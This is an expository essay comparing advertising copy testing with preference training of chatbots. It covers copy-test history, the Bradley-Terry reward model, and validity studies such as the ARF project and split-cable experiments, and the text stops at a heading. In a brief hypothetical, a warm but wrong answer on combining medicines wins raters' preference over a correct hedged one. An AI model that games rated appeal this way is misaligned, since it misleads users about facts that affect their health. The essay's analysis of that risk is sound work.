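# Copy testing and the training of language models on human ratings

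## What copy tests and preference training measure

Copy testing is market research in which people respond to an advertisement before the advertiser pays to run it ("copy" is the trade's word for an advertisement's text). Preference training is a stage in building chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or a model of people's judgements, choose between answers, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like the chosen ones. The two practices arose most of a century apart, but both follow the same basic procedure of showing people two texts, asking which is better, and using more of the one they prefer.

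Copy testing and preference training both use people's first reaction to a text, which is easy to collect, as a guide to something harder to observe. Advertisers want to know whether an advertisement will sell, and developers of an assistant want to know whether an answer is true and useful. Advertising researchers were already debating in the 1920s how good a guide the first reaction is, and much of their debate applies to language models with little change.

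### What copy tests ask

Pechmann and Andrews, in *Copy Test Methods to Pretest Advertisements*, place the copy test between focus groups, which are held while the agency is still sketching ideas, and tracking surveys, which are run once the campaign is on air. In a copy test, researchers collect and statistically analyse numerical data on how people respond to a finished or nearly finished advertisement. According to Ambler and Goldstein, in *Copy testing*, the test is meant to show the agency how to improve the advertisement and to help the client decide whether to run it. A measure can serve one purpose and fail at the other, which may partly explain why the industry has long disagreed about what to ask.

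The first widely used copy tests measured behaviour. *The History of Copytesting* recounts that before 1920 more than a third of the advertisements in general magazines carried a return coupon, and advertisers counted how many came back. They got these results only after paying for the space. The maker of Ipana toothpaste also found that most of its coupons came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used the product. So researchers turned to likely buyers and asked them to compare two or more advertisements before any large spending. This "opinion ratings" method fell out of favour in the early 1930s. People could say which advertisement was more believable or interesting, but researchers doubted that they could say which one would work. Of all the advertising methods, opinion ratings most resemble the comparisons now used to train language models.

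Recognition tests came next. In 1931 George Gallup, later famous for opinion polls, asked readers of *Liberty* and rival magazines which items they had noticed and read, and in 1933 the psychologist Daniel Starch began selling a regular service on the same principle. An interviewer asked whether the reader had noted an advertisement and, if so, had read most of it. The method was inexpensive, and it used real readers of real issues, whereas earlier studies had shown pages to students. But the reader only had to claim to have seen the advertisement. *Schools of Advertising Research* adds that interviewers had little control over how long ago the reader had seen it, or whether the reader had seen it in that magazine.

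In the late 1930s Gallup, dissatisfied with recognition tests, began giving people the name of a brand and asking them to prove they remembered its advertisement by describing what it had told them. This method suited radio, which had no page to show people, and it spread in the 1940s. The best-known version was day-after recall, from the research firm Burke. Interviewers telephoned or visited audience members one day after a commercial and counted how many remembered it, with and without prompting. *Copy Testing*, an entry in a marketing dictionary, calls day-after recall the predominant measure of the 1950s and 1960s and says it became a staple because Procter & Gamble adopted it. The reasoning behind recall tests was that a message nobody remembers is unlikely to influence a purchase the following week.

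The researcher Horace Schwerin objected that "a claim can be well remembered but completely unimportant to the prospective buyer". In the early 1950s he introduced a test that measured persuasion instead, by having people choose brands before and after seeing the commercials. The research firm ARS later bought his company. In the ARS version, as Pechmann and Andrews describe it, 400 to 1,000 people come to a research facility, ostensibly to evaluate a television pilot. They choose the brands they would most like to win in a raffle from lists, watch the programme with the test advertisement and several unrelated ones inside it, then choose again for a second raffle. The raw score is the percentage who choose the advertised brand afterwards minus the percentage who chose it beforehand, so a rise from 20% to 26% gives a score of 6. ARS then corrects the score for the brand's market share using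 a secret formula.

Procter & Gamble adopted this score too, and during the 1970s and 1980s the industry came to rely on it. Critics objected that the score depends on the type of product and on how well people already know the brand, and that the first round of choosing may influence the second. Some firms have since dropped the first round and compare people who saw the advertisement with a matched group who did not. The raffle also limits the method to cheap packaged goods, since the firm has to hand out the prizes.

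Researchers never agreed on whether liking a commercial had anything to do with selling. Rosser Reeves, who ran the Ted Bates agency, denied that it did, and produced commercials for the painkiller Anacin that many people found maddening. William Wells and colleagues thought it did, and built scales to rate it. Their 1971 scales covered humour, vigour, sensuousness, uniqueness, personal relevance and irritation. The Viewer Response Profile of 1979 measured how people felt after a commercial rather than what they had learned from it.

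Firms also use scales of this kind as diagnostics, to find out why an advertisement scored as it did and what the agency should fix. Some critics found diagnostics of little use for deciding whether to run the advertisement. None of the older families of measures disappeared. Magazine publishers still use recognition, and most commercial systems now combine several measures. The competition between measures was serious enough that the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, spent eight years comparing the main ones with sales.

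### The PACT principles

In 1982 a group of 21 leading agencies, including J. Walter Thompson, Ogilvy & Mather and Young & Rubicam, published a statement called PACT, for Positioning Advertising Copy Testing. It set out nine conditions for a good test without prescribing a particular method. A good test measures something relevant to the advertisement's objectives, and agency and client agree in advance how they will use the result. It takes several measurements, because one is generally inadequate. It is based on a model of how people receive, understand and respond to a message. It allows that people may need to see the advertisement more than once, compares only versions finished to the same degree, and controls for the setting. Its sample is carefully defined, and it is demonstrably reliable and valid.

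The statement's central demands were for several measures and for demonstrated validity. Bruner and King, in *Assessing Progress In Advertising-Related Scale Development & Usage*, trace it to a worry that agencies relied too heavily on single questions that nobody had validated, and they found that few studies took up the recommendations afterwards. A test is reliable if it gives the same advertisement the same score twice, and valid if it gives higher scores to advertisements that work better. Only evidence from outside the test can establish validity, so a firm can make a test more reliable by interviewing more people and still not know whether it is valid.

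Pechmann and Andrews add a tenth condition, that a test include either a baseline taken before people see the advertisement or a control group that never sees it. Without either, a researcher knows what viewers think but cannot tell how much of it the advertisement caused.

### Preference training in three steps

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. Developers typically start with a model they have already trained on example answers to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

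Developers collect comparisons from raters, who read a prompt and two answers and then mark a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually uses only which answer won. Some raters are paid workers who follow long written instructions, and others are ordinary chatbot users who are shown two answers or a thumbs-up button. A small contract with a data company costs around $500,000 and lasts about six weeks. According to Lambert, developers pay for ratings because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one even when they could not have written either. The winning answer may not be correct, because it only has to beat one alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

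The second step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The formula fits if A scores one point more than B, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. With equal scores, the probability of preferring A is one half, and with A three points ahead, it is about 0.95. In practice, most pairs get only a few votes, and training adjusts the reward model's scores across many thousands of pairs to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

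The predicted votes depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same votes as scores of 102 and 101, so the scale has no zero point above which an answer counts as good. The formula also contains nothing about why people chose as they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of the answer the rater happens to be using. If raters respond to both accuracy and a confident tone, both earn reward, and a single score combines them.

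In the third step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The cycle repeats many times, and no person reads most of the answers. The reward model's score is a proxy, a quantity that developers measure and optimise in place of the one they want. This step is a little less like copy testing, which picks among a few existing advertisements, because the language model learns to write new text that scores well.

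### Who does the rating in 2026

Human feedback now supplies only part of the training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against a known solution, which works for mathematics and code. With rubrics, developers break quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each, and the judgements are combined into one score. Even when a program can check correctness, developers have to decide whether to also reward style, consistency or length.

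Price explains much of the shift from human to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* (2026), Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback has become the default. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Leading developers guard their human data as an advantage over competitors.

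Two released systems show the range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes using rules and test cases for whatever a program can check. For everything else, its developers replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which grades answers against rubrics. They train its grading along with its writing, using what they call "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Anthropic says it still uses workers for "preference selection", as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in the September 2026 system card (the report on testing issued with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much each source counts in the newest models.

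Replacing human raters with AI raters does not necessarily change what the ratings measure. Reward models that write a critique before giving a score, such as those *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains on an open collection of human comparisons, may assess an answer more thoroughly than a hurried worker does. But they are still trained to match people's preferences. Checking an answer against a known solution tests correctness instead, but most of what people ask an assistant has no known solution.

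### Appeal, effect and merit

"Which is better?" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in both fields comes from sliding between them.

*Rated appeal* is how favourably people judge a text when asked how much they like it, how good or convincing it seems, or whether they prefer it to another. *Measured effect* is the change a text causes in belief, intention or behaviour. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who saw the text with people who saw a different one or none. *Merit* is whether the text is true and useful to its reader, by some standard other than the reader's first impression.

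The old opinion ratings, the liking scales and the comparisons in preference training all measure appeal. In preference training, the rater says which answer is better, but nobody checks how the answer affected the rater's beliefs or whether acting on it would have turned out well. Recognition and recall measure memory, which is at most a step toward an effect. The ARS persuasion score comes closer to measuring an effect, but without an unexposed group, some of the shift could come from asking people twice.

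The copy tests for the US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which Pechmann and Andrews describe, measured appeal and effect separately in one study. For each advertisement, researchers recruited 600 teenagers in shopping malls and randomly assigned half of them to watch it. The viewers rated its effectiveness, believability, attention-getting power and strength of argument. Both groups then answered the same questions about drugs and their own intentions to use them. The ratings served only as diagnostics. The recommendation to air an advertisement depended on whether viewers had stronger anti-drug beliefs, or weaker intentions to use drugs, than the teenagers who had not seen it. An advertisement that weakened those beliefs or strengthened those intentions failed, however highly viewers had rated it. One weakness of the design was that it included many questions without a statistical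 correction, so about one in twenty would show an effect by chance.

Judging merit also requires a check against the facts. The same research methods can provide half of this check. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission uses copy tests to find out whether an advertisement leaves buyers with a false belief.

Appeal may not predict effect, since people may enjoy a commercial and buy nothing, or find it irritating and buy the product. Effect is also different from merit, because a text can change many people's minds in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together. A warm, fluent answer wrongly says yes, while a dry, hedged one correctly says no. A rater with no training in pharmacology may well prefer the warm answer. If the user believes it and takes both medicines, the answer has high appeal, a large effect and very little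 merit.

An advertiser wants ads that influence people, and loses money when people like an ad but aren't influenced by it. Users of an assistant want good answers, so a wrong answer that they like does little harm if it persuades nobody, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more persuasive.

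## Ratings compared with sales

To find out whether a copy test works, a researcher has to know how much an advertisement increased sales. This is hard to measure because sales also depend on prices, shop displays and what competitors do. A split-cable experiment avoids most of this problem. A cable operator sends one commercial to some households, and a different commercial or a different amount of advertising to similar households. A research firm records what both groups buy. If one group buys more of the brand, the advertising is probably the reason.

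These experiments are slow and expensive, and the advertisers who pay for them own the results. Little published evidence connects copy tests with sales, and much of it comes from firms that sell copy tests.

### Five pairs of commercials

The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) ran the main independent comparison, the Copy Research Validity Project. The idea came from a 1977 speech in which Ted Dunn suggested that companies' files already held the answer. Haley and Baldinger recount in *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* that a committee spent three years looking for usable cases and found very few. Some companies would not release theirs, and the rest came too heavily from certain firms or showed no clear difference in sales. The committee then calculated that an experiment covering every aspect of copy testing would need 6,480 conditions and cost about $2 billion. Even a six-condition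 version, priced at $750,000, did not attract enough money. It went ahead because commercial copy-testing firms ran half of the tests at their own expense. The ARF promised to keep the firms' names secret, and the firms promised not to promote the results, however well they did.

The committee also saved money by starting from sales results. It looked for advertisers whose split-cable experiments had already shown that one commercial in a pair sold more than the other, and copy tested only those pairs, using people who had not seen the commercials. If it had copy tested first and then waited for sales figures, it would have spent much of its budget on pairs that sold equally well. To qualify, both commercials had to be new and the only ones the brand was running in the test area, with little print advertising alongside and at least six months of sales data. The committee wanted ten pairs,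 but by 1989 it had five and was running short of funds.

In each of the five pairs, one commercial outsold the other by 8% to 41%. All ten commercials advertised established brands of food or of health and beauty products. Researchers tested each pair with six methods and interviewed 400 to 500 people per method for each pair, or 12,000 to 15,000 in all.

Three of the methods used real broadcasts and followed the research firms' normal procedures, which remain confidential. For the other three, interviewers recruited people in shopping centres to watch a ten-minute programme with one break of three commercials. They then asked questions for about half an hour, including some about two unrelated product categories, so that viewers could not tell which brand was being tested. In one of these methods, interviewers asked questions both before and after the programme, and in another they asked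 them only afterwards. In the third, they showed the tested commercial again before the questions began.

Haley and Baldinger scored each measure in two ways. The first was how often the better seller got the higher score, by any margin. Companies often use copy tests this way, partly because a manager who runs the lower-scoring commercial cannot defend the choice if sales fall. The second was how often the better seller scored higher by a margin statistically significant at the 80% level, a fairly lenient standard. Guessing would give 50% on the first count and, by their estimate, 20% on the second. The table shows the leading measures.

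| Measure | Better seller scored higher | Better seller scored significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the ad is "one of the best I've seen recently" | 93% | 40% |
| Liking the commercial (average on a five-point scale) | 87% | 60% |
| Naming the brand after hearing only the product category | 87% | 47% |
| Agreeing that the ad "told me something new" about the product | 87% | 40% |
| Overall rating of the brand (average) | 84% | 37% |
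| First brand that comes to mind in the category | 73% | 33% |
| Describing the ad's situation or visuals | 67% | 38% |
| Describing the ad's main point | 60% | 40% |

Haley and Baldinger called the result for liking "undoubtedly the most surprising finding in the study". Generations of applied researchers had been taught not to ask viewers to judge commercials as experts, and most people in the trade believed that a commercial was meant to sell, whether or not anyone enjoyed it. Van Pelt, a senior vice president at the copy-testing firm Gallup & Robinson, wrote that the result had surprised his company too, which had always been wary of commercials that entertain people without making the brand part of the entertainment.

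Another surprise was that persuasion measures worked better when people rated the brand once, after the commercial, than when they chose brands before and after it, as in the ARS persuasion test. *1990s to Present*, a short history of copy testing, lists this among the project's controversial results.

The top measures in the table had very similar scores. Most appeared in all three shopping-centre methods, which gives 15 verdicts each (five pairs times three methods). A score of 93% means 14 of the 15 were correct, and 87% means 13 were. The "one of the best" question had one more correct verdict than unprompted brand recall.

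The results also do not support the idea that advertisers must choose between pleasing people and informing them. "Told me something new" did as well as average liking on the simple count. When Haley and Baldinger looked at which answers went together, information and enjoyment formed separate groups, both linked to sales. They concluded that likeable commercials were as likely to be informative as entertaining. The researcher Alex Biel, whose work they describe, divided likeability into five components: meaningfulness, ingenuity, energy, warmth and a negative one for commercials that irritate people. The project compared rated appeal with measured effect, but nobody in it checked whether the new things viewers felt they had learned were true.

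Biel also offered several reasons why better-liked commercials might sell more. Viewers may leave the room less often when a likeable commercial comes on. They may also think about it more, argue with it less, trust the advertiser more, or transfer their good feeling about the commercial to the brand. If the first reason is the main one, a well-liked commercial sells more because people see it more often, and each viewing may be no more persuasive. Liking would then predict sales on television, where people can look away, but might not predict them where people read or watch to the end whether they like it or not.

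### What five pairs can show

The project's percentages apply only to pairs in which one commercial clearly outsold the other. The committee left out pairs with no sales difference and rejected some with statistically significant differences of only one or two percentage points. Haley and Baldinger said they thought a copy test was more likely, in ordinary use, to show a difference where sales showed none, but they judged that they would learn less from such cases and could not afford them anyway. The project therefore can't be used to estimate how often a copy test favors one of two commercials that sell equally well.

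The missing cases could matter a great deal. Suppose that of every 100 pairs an advertiser tests, 25 differ in sales as much as the ARF's pairs did (a number invented for this example) and the other 75 sell equally well. Average liking was significantly higher for the better-selling commercial in 60% of the ARF's pairs, so it should be for 15 of the 25. At the 80% level, about one comparison in five shows a significant difference by chance when people like the two commercials equally, which adds 15 false winners from the other 75. Half of the apparent winners would then sell no better than their rivals. The true share could easily be higher, because people may like one commercial more than another that sells equally well, and a larger sample would make a significant difference more likely in those pairs.

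Wrongly declaring a winner between two commercials that sell equally well loses no sales, but it wastes money if the agency has rewritten a good commercial to raise its score or if the advertiser spends more on the supposed winner.

Luck is another problem. With five pairs, a measure with no connection to sales gets all five right with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Haley and Baldinger give this figure themselves, as some reassurance about the small sample. It would be reassuring if they had named one measure in advance. But the project tried 35. If all 35 were worthless and independent of one another, the probability that at least one would get a perfect score is

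$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{35} \approx 0.67$$

So a perfect score somewhere on the list would be more likely than not, even if no copy test had ever predicted a sale.

This sum is only a guide, because the measures were far from independent. Haley and Baldinger report a correlation of 0.87 between the persuasion measures and the liking measures. Van Pelt found a similar pattern among individual viewers of eight television commercials, with liking and brand rating correlated at 0.66 and recall correlated with either of them at 0.13 or less. He suggested that a liking question may be an easier way of asking about persuasion, because people don't feel they are promising to buy anything. If so, part of the dispute over liking and persuasion was about how to word the question. Correlated measures tend to succeed or fail together, so a list of 35 gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score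 than the sum assumes, but when one measure scores well by luck, others are likely to as well.

Using three shopping-centre methods instead of one adds very little to the evidence that ratings predict sales, because that evidence depends on the number of pairs, and all three methods tested the same five. If the 15 verdicts were independent, a worthless measure would get 14 or more right only once in 2,048 tries, and there would be no serious doubt about the success of the "one of the best" question. But if the better seller in a pair happened to be more likeable for some reason unconnected with its sales, shoppers would probably rate it more likeable under all three methods. Repeating the interviews does show that the ratings are stable.

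It seems unlikely that every measure was useless. Eight measures got all five pairs right in at least one of the shopping-centre methods. If 35 worthless, independent measures had each gone through all three methods, we would expect only about three to do that. But the eight overlap. Three were versions of liking or "one of the best", and a fourth asked whether the commercial was boring, so together they measure perhaps four or five different things. Five pairs are also too few to rank them.

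Combining measures did not help much. Some large advertisers already multiplied a persuasion score by a recall score, so Haley and Baldinger tried multiplying the best measures from different families. Five of the combinations, including persuasion with liking and recall with liking, were right on 14 of the 15 verdicts, and none was right on all 15. The "one of the best" question alone was also right on 14.

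Shopping-centre tests predicted sales better than broadcast tests did, but this may be because of where the tests were held. Researchers ran the shopping-centre tests near the towns that supplied the sales figures, while the broadcast tests used their normal spread of cities, and the same commercial often scores differently from one city to another.

### The case against liking

The project's official conclusion was that copy testing works, that every family of measures contains something useful, and that the results give no grounds for rejecting any measure. Haley and Baldinger added that nobody should use liking as the only test. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, called this conclusion "placatory" and reanalysed the data. They required a measure to be right at least 90% of the time and to beat chance at the 10% level of significance.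 Most of the 35 measures failed, and they rejected these for general use. About half of the measures that passed involved liking, so they thought the project had overstated liking's importance. They also cited later tests in which liking failed as a general measure and persuasion measured before and after viewing looked more promising.

Both sides had a point about the 35 measures. With five pairs, a measure had to be right on all five to meet the 90% standard, since four out of five is only 80%. Most advertisers would be glad to have a measure that picks the better seller 80% of the time, yet it would get all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and so fail this standard about two times in three. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a measure is worthless, as Haley and Baldinger had argued. But an advertiser who is about to spend millions based on a score wants evidence that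 the score predicts sales, and there was none for most of the 35 measures.

Measuring persuasion before and after viewing did comparatively badly in the project itself, so the argument for it rests on the later tests. The ARF's side published a short reply, *A rejoinder to 'Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project'* (1994), thanking the critics for seeing the value of comparing commercials in pairs.

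Another objection is that one group of people rated the commercials and a different group, in other towns, bought the products. The commercial that people liked more usually sold more, but the people who liked it may not have been the kind who bought the product. This doesn't matter if an advertiser only wants to choose between two finished commercials, but it does if the agency assumes that liking caused the sales and tries to make its next commercial more likeable.

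Bergkvist and Rossiter (2005), in *Does ad likability in copy testing predict the ad's campaign performance?*, copy tested four advertisements, chosen to cover cheap and expensive purchases and both practical and pleasurable products. They then showed the advertisements to the same people in a simulated campaign and measured their opinions of the brands again. For all four advertisements, people who liked the advertisement more in the copy test also responded better to its brand during that test, but how much they had liked it no longer predicted their response to the brand after the campaign.

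A simple explanation is that people in a good mood about a commercial give high marks to everything on the questionnaire, including the brand, and then the mood passes. If so, a strong correlation between liking and brand attitude, measured in one sitting, would be poor evidence that liking has a lasting effect. But the experiment used only four advertisements and a simulated campaign, and it measured responses to brands, whereas the ARF had measured purchases. If likeable commercials sell mainly because people at home don't switch them off, a simulated campaign might miss the effect altogether.

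### What 389 experiments showed

Lodish and his colleagues (1995) analysed far more sales evidence in *How TV-Advertising Works*, which used 389 split-cable experiments from BehaviorScan, a service of the research firm Information Resources, Inc. (IRI). Some experiments compared different commercials, and others compared different amounts of advertising. The sponsors of 140 of the experiments also filled in questionnaires about their strategy, media plans and commercials.

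The team's results did not support several of the trade's beliefs. For example, spending more relative to competitors did not generally increase sales. Advertising was more likely to raise sales when a brand changed its strategy, commercials or choice of media, in categories that people buy often and where shops do little promotion of their own. The standard copy-test measures of recall and persuasion were not strongly related to the advertising's effect on sales.

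Lodish's result is better evidence than the ARF's in one respect, because it includes failures and ties rather than only experiments picked for having a clear winner. It is weaker in that the scores came from whatever copy tests the sponsors happened to use, and the comparison probably rests on no more than the 140 experiments with questionnaires. Mixing scores from different firms and procedures would weaken a correlation even if some of the tests were good. The result counts against the assumption that any standard copy test will do, but a particular test could still be better than the rest. It also provides no evidence about liking, the measure that had done best for the ARF.

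Hu, Lodish and Krieger later updated the sales results in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, but described their work as only a partial update because they lacked resources. The original study had included detailed survey information about each advertisement's strategy and tactics, which a new comparison with copy tests would have required.

Lodish advised measuring sales rather than trying to predict them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, television advertising that worked raised sales by 18% on average. In the snack maker Frito-Lay's own experiments, successful commercials raised sales by about 15%, and the effect was visible within three months in all but one case. Such a testing system costs a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with millions for a campaign. But an advertiser has to finish a commercial and air it before running the experiment.

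### The seller's evidence for the ARS score

The firm behind the ARS persuasion score had contrary evidence of its own. Blair and Kuse (2004), in *Better Practices in Advertising Can Change a Cost of Doing Business*, compared the scores of 332 commercials with the change in each brand's market share from the four weeks before the commercial aired to the four weeks after. The correlation was 0.71. Over a whole quarter, with 285 cases, it was 0.72, so the score accounted for about half of the variation in share changes. The amount of advertising a brand bought had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in its share.

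Blair and Kuse both worked for the company that sold the score. Kuse later made the same case for the Marketing Accountability Standards Board in a set of slides, *Characteristics of an "Ideal Metric" and Practices* (2010). He was a charter director of the board, an industry group that had judged the score to be "ideal". The slides covered more cases than before, 379 from 175 brands in seven countries, and the correlation was unchanged.

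A correlation of 0.72 is very high for research of this kind, but it does not answer the question that the ARF asked. The 332 cases were not experiments. A brand that launches a strong new commercial may also be launching a new product, cutting its price or getting into more shops in the same month, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the commercial. The cases also come from many brands and markets, and people switch brands much more easily in some markets than in others. Where they switch easily, more of them will change their choice in the raffle and market shares will move more, so scores would be correlated with changes in market share even if they did not measure how good the commercials were.

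Kuse's own figures suggest that this is a serious problem. He reports that the structure of the market explains 51% of the variation in ARS scores, and the value of the brand's offer another 19%. The content of the commercial and the way it communicates explain 8%. Market structure doesn't help an advertiser choose between two commercials for the same brand, because both face the same market. This is why the ARF compared pairs of commercials from the same brand.

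The correlation also depends a good deal on a few very successful commercials. In Blair and Kuse's data, the 29 commercials that scored 12 or more were followed by an average gain of 5.4 share points, and none of those brands lost share. But 54% of the roughly 10,000 commercials the firm had tested most recently scored below 4. Kuse says two scores must differ by about two points before the firm treats the difference as real, at 90% confidence. Many pairs of ordinary commercials must differ by less than that. The score seems to be good for identifying an exceptional commercial but much less useful for choosing between two average ones, which is what most copy tests are for.

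Another of the firm's findings, that 94% of advertisements have a positive effect on sales, is circular. Blair and Kuse got the figure by taking the share of commercials that scored above zero in the laboratory and assuming that all of them would increase sales. They did not observe the effect in sales data.

The best evidence for the score comes from split-cable experiments. Kuse reports that the better-selling commercial had the higher score in all seven comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 128 tries. It had the higher recall in two out of seven. For experiments that varied the amount of advertising, he reports a correlation of 0.90 between the score and the effect on sales. These results avoid the problems of the before-and-after comparisons, and seven pairs is two more than the ARF had. But the firm found the cases, ran the copy tests and published the results itself. The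 ARF had a steering committee drawn from across the industry and kept the names of the competing firms secret.

Kuse also quotes a 1997 review that called liking and recall "no better than the 50-50 coin toss" as predictors of sales. He reports that recall was right in 14 of 27 split-cable tests. The ARF had found that recall was right 87% of the time, but that figure is for one question, which asked people to name the brand after hearing only the product category. Haley and Baldinger found that recall predicted sales less well when interviewers gave more hints, so the two results may be compatible if the recall Kuse meant came from questions with more hints. The two sides clearly disagree about liking, and neither had enough pairs to settle it.

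### The argument between Blair and Lodish

In a 1996 review, the advertising scholar John Philip Jones and Margaret Henderson Blair, of the ARS company, wrote that advertisers could identify commercials that sell before airing them "if the proper measurement tools are used". They criticized the study of the 389 experiments for "poor data hygiene". Lodish (1997), in *Jones, J.P. and Blair, M.H. on Measuring Advertising Effects*, replied that the data were impeccable and that his study did not support their claim. He also criticized Jones's Short Term Advertising Strength, a measure of whether households buy more of a brand soon after seeing its advertising. When Lodish's team applied it to campaigns that BehaviorScan had tested, its results had little association with those of the experiments.

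Almost everyone in the argument had something to sell. Blair's company sold the persuasion score, and Kuse lists Jones among the people who had audited it. IRI sold split-cable experiments, which look more attractive to an advertiser who no longer trusts cheap pretests. Van Pelt's article praising the ARF project also announced his firm's new copy test, which used the project's findings. These commercial motives make it important to know who chose the cases, though they don't show that anyone's numbers were wrong. The seller chose the cases in the evidence for the ARS score.

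Lodish had the stronger position on the narrow question of whether standard copy tests predict sales, because his evidence came from controlled experiments and included the failures. Jones and Blair reasonably replied that a particular test can be good even if tests in general do poorly. To make that reply convincing, they needed an outsider to compare the ARS score with the results of a large set of experiments, including ties, and count how often the score was right.

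### Evidence since 2000

*1990s to Present* describes the ARF project as still the only independent study to have compared the major copy-testing methods with sales. According to MediaVillage's *The Effect of Creative on Sales Is Dwindling*, the research firm Comscore bought the ARS company in 2010 and later sold it. Kuse's 2010 slides disclose that the company's management had changed since the audit of its score, and recommend another audit.

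Findley, Johnson and colleagues (2020) give the most substantial recent defence of this kind of measure in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of TV's Brand-Building Power*. One of them works for MSW Research, which now runs a persuasion test of the same design, and another had audited the ARS score in the 1980s. They repeat the claim that the change in people's choices explains more than half of the variation in market share changes within a quarter. Every brand whose commercial scored 21 or more held or gained share, with an average gain of 5.1 points. Share held or rose for 68% of brands whose commercials scored from 5 to 6.9, and for 52% of those whose commercials scored below 3.5. As in the older data, the highest scores are a strong sign that a brand will hold or gain share, but differences among lower scores change the odds only slightly.

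A 2016 study by Armstrong, Du, Green and colleagues, included in the collection of abstracts *Research on Advertising Research*, also bears on the question, though less directly. In it, copy tests picked the more effective of two advertisements 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the study measured effectiveness by how many people remembered the advertisement the next day. Whether such memory is closely related to sales was one of the points in dispute, so the 59% cannot be compared with the ARF's figures.

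The same collection describes a study that used sales. In 1986, Stewart and Furse had examined more than 150 creative devices to see which were associated with high copy-test scores. Thirty years later, Hartnett, Kennedy, Sharp and colleagues looked for the same devices in 312 television commercials from several countries and compared each device with short-term sales. Many of the devices associated with sales were different from those associated with high scores, and no single device explained much of the variation in sales. Some of the difference between the studies may be due to changing tastes or to the commercials coming from different places. Still, an agency that had learned from the 1986 results how to get high scores would have had little reason to expect higher sales from many of those devices.

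## Rated persuasiveness compared with changes of mind

Researchers who study health campaigns have an easier job than those who compare ratings with sales. They can show people a message about smoking or vaccination and ask what they now believe or intend to do, or ask weeks later what they did. They also have plenty of ratings, because health agencies copy test their messages too.

Researchers who test campaign messages usually ask about perceived message effectiveness, the rater's judgement of how persuasive a message is or would be. This is a form of rated appeal, but it is closer than liking to a campaign's goal. Some questions are about the message, such as whether it is convincing, powerful or attention-grabbing. Others are about the rater, such as how much an advertisement discourages that person from vaping. Researchers often treat the two kinds as interchangeable or mix them in one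 scale. Noar, Bell and colleagues counted 126 different measures in their review of 75 studies of tobacco campaigns.

### The evidence in favour of ratings

By 2007 these ratings were common in campaign research. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pointed out in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* that researchers had assumed the ratings were valid without demonstrating it. Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended. They had raised this figure to allow for imprecise questionnaires, a step called correction for attenuation, so the correlation in the raw data was lower. They concluded that the results showed the value of such ratings for developing campaigns.

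A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in attitudes, which is respectable for a few survey questions. But people often rated the message and reported their attitude in the same sitting, and someone who has just called a message convincing may feel obliged to agree with it. A later meta-analysis by Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer avoided this problem by including only studies that followed people over time. It found six, from three research teams, all about advertisements urging adult smokers to quit. Smokers who had rated the advertisements as more effective later had stronger intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and were more likely to quit or try to (0.20). Both correlations are smaller than 0.41, as one would expect with a delay and a harder outcome, but not negligible.

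The kind of question people are asked seems to matter. Brennan and colleagues found that smokers' ratings of how an advertisement affected them personally predicted their smoking three weeks later, but their ratings of the advertisement itself did not.

There is also some evidence about whether people are persuaded because a message seems strong or call it strong because they already agree with it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) reports five studies of 119 to 237 people each, all of which favoured the first explanation. However, only the fifth was an experiment. In the other four, the researchers chose between the explanations by fitting statistical models to people's answers. Later data suggest that both explanations are partly right. During The Real Cost, the US Food and Drug Administration's campaign against youth smoking,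 researchers surveyed 1,128 young people five times, roughly eight months apart. Those who rated the advertisements highly in one survey tended to hold stronger anti-smoking beliefs in the next, and those with stronger beliefs in one survey tended to give higher ratings in the following one.

Not every study finds a link between ratings and changes of mind. In *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*, a randomised trial with young adults, people who rated the vaping messages more highly did not have weaker intentions to vape. They did have weaker intentions to try cigarettes, which were not the messages' main subject. Higher ratings were also associated with more concern about nicotine addiction and, later, a stronger belief that vaping is harmful, but neither result was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

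### Choosing the better of two messages

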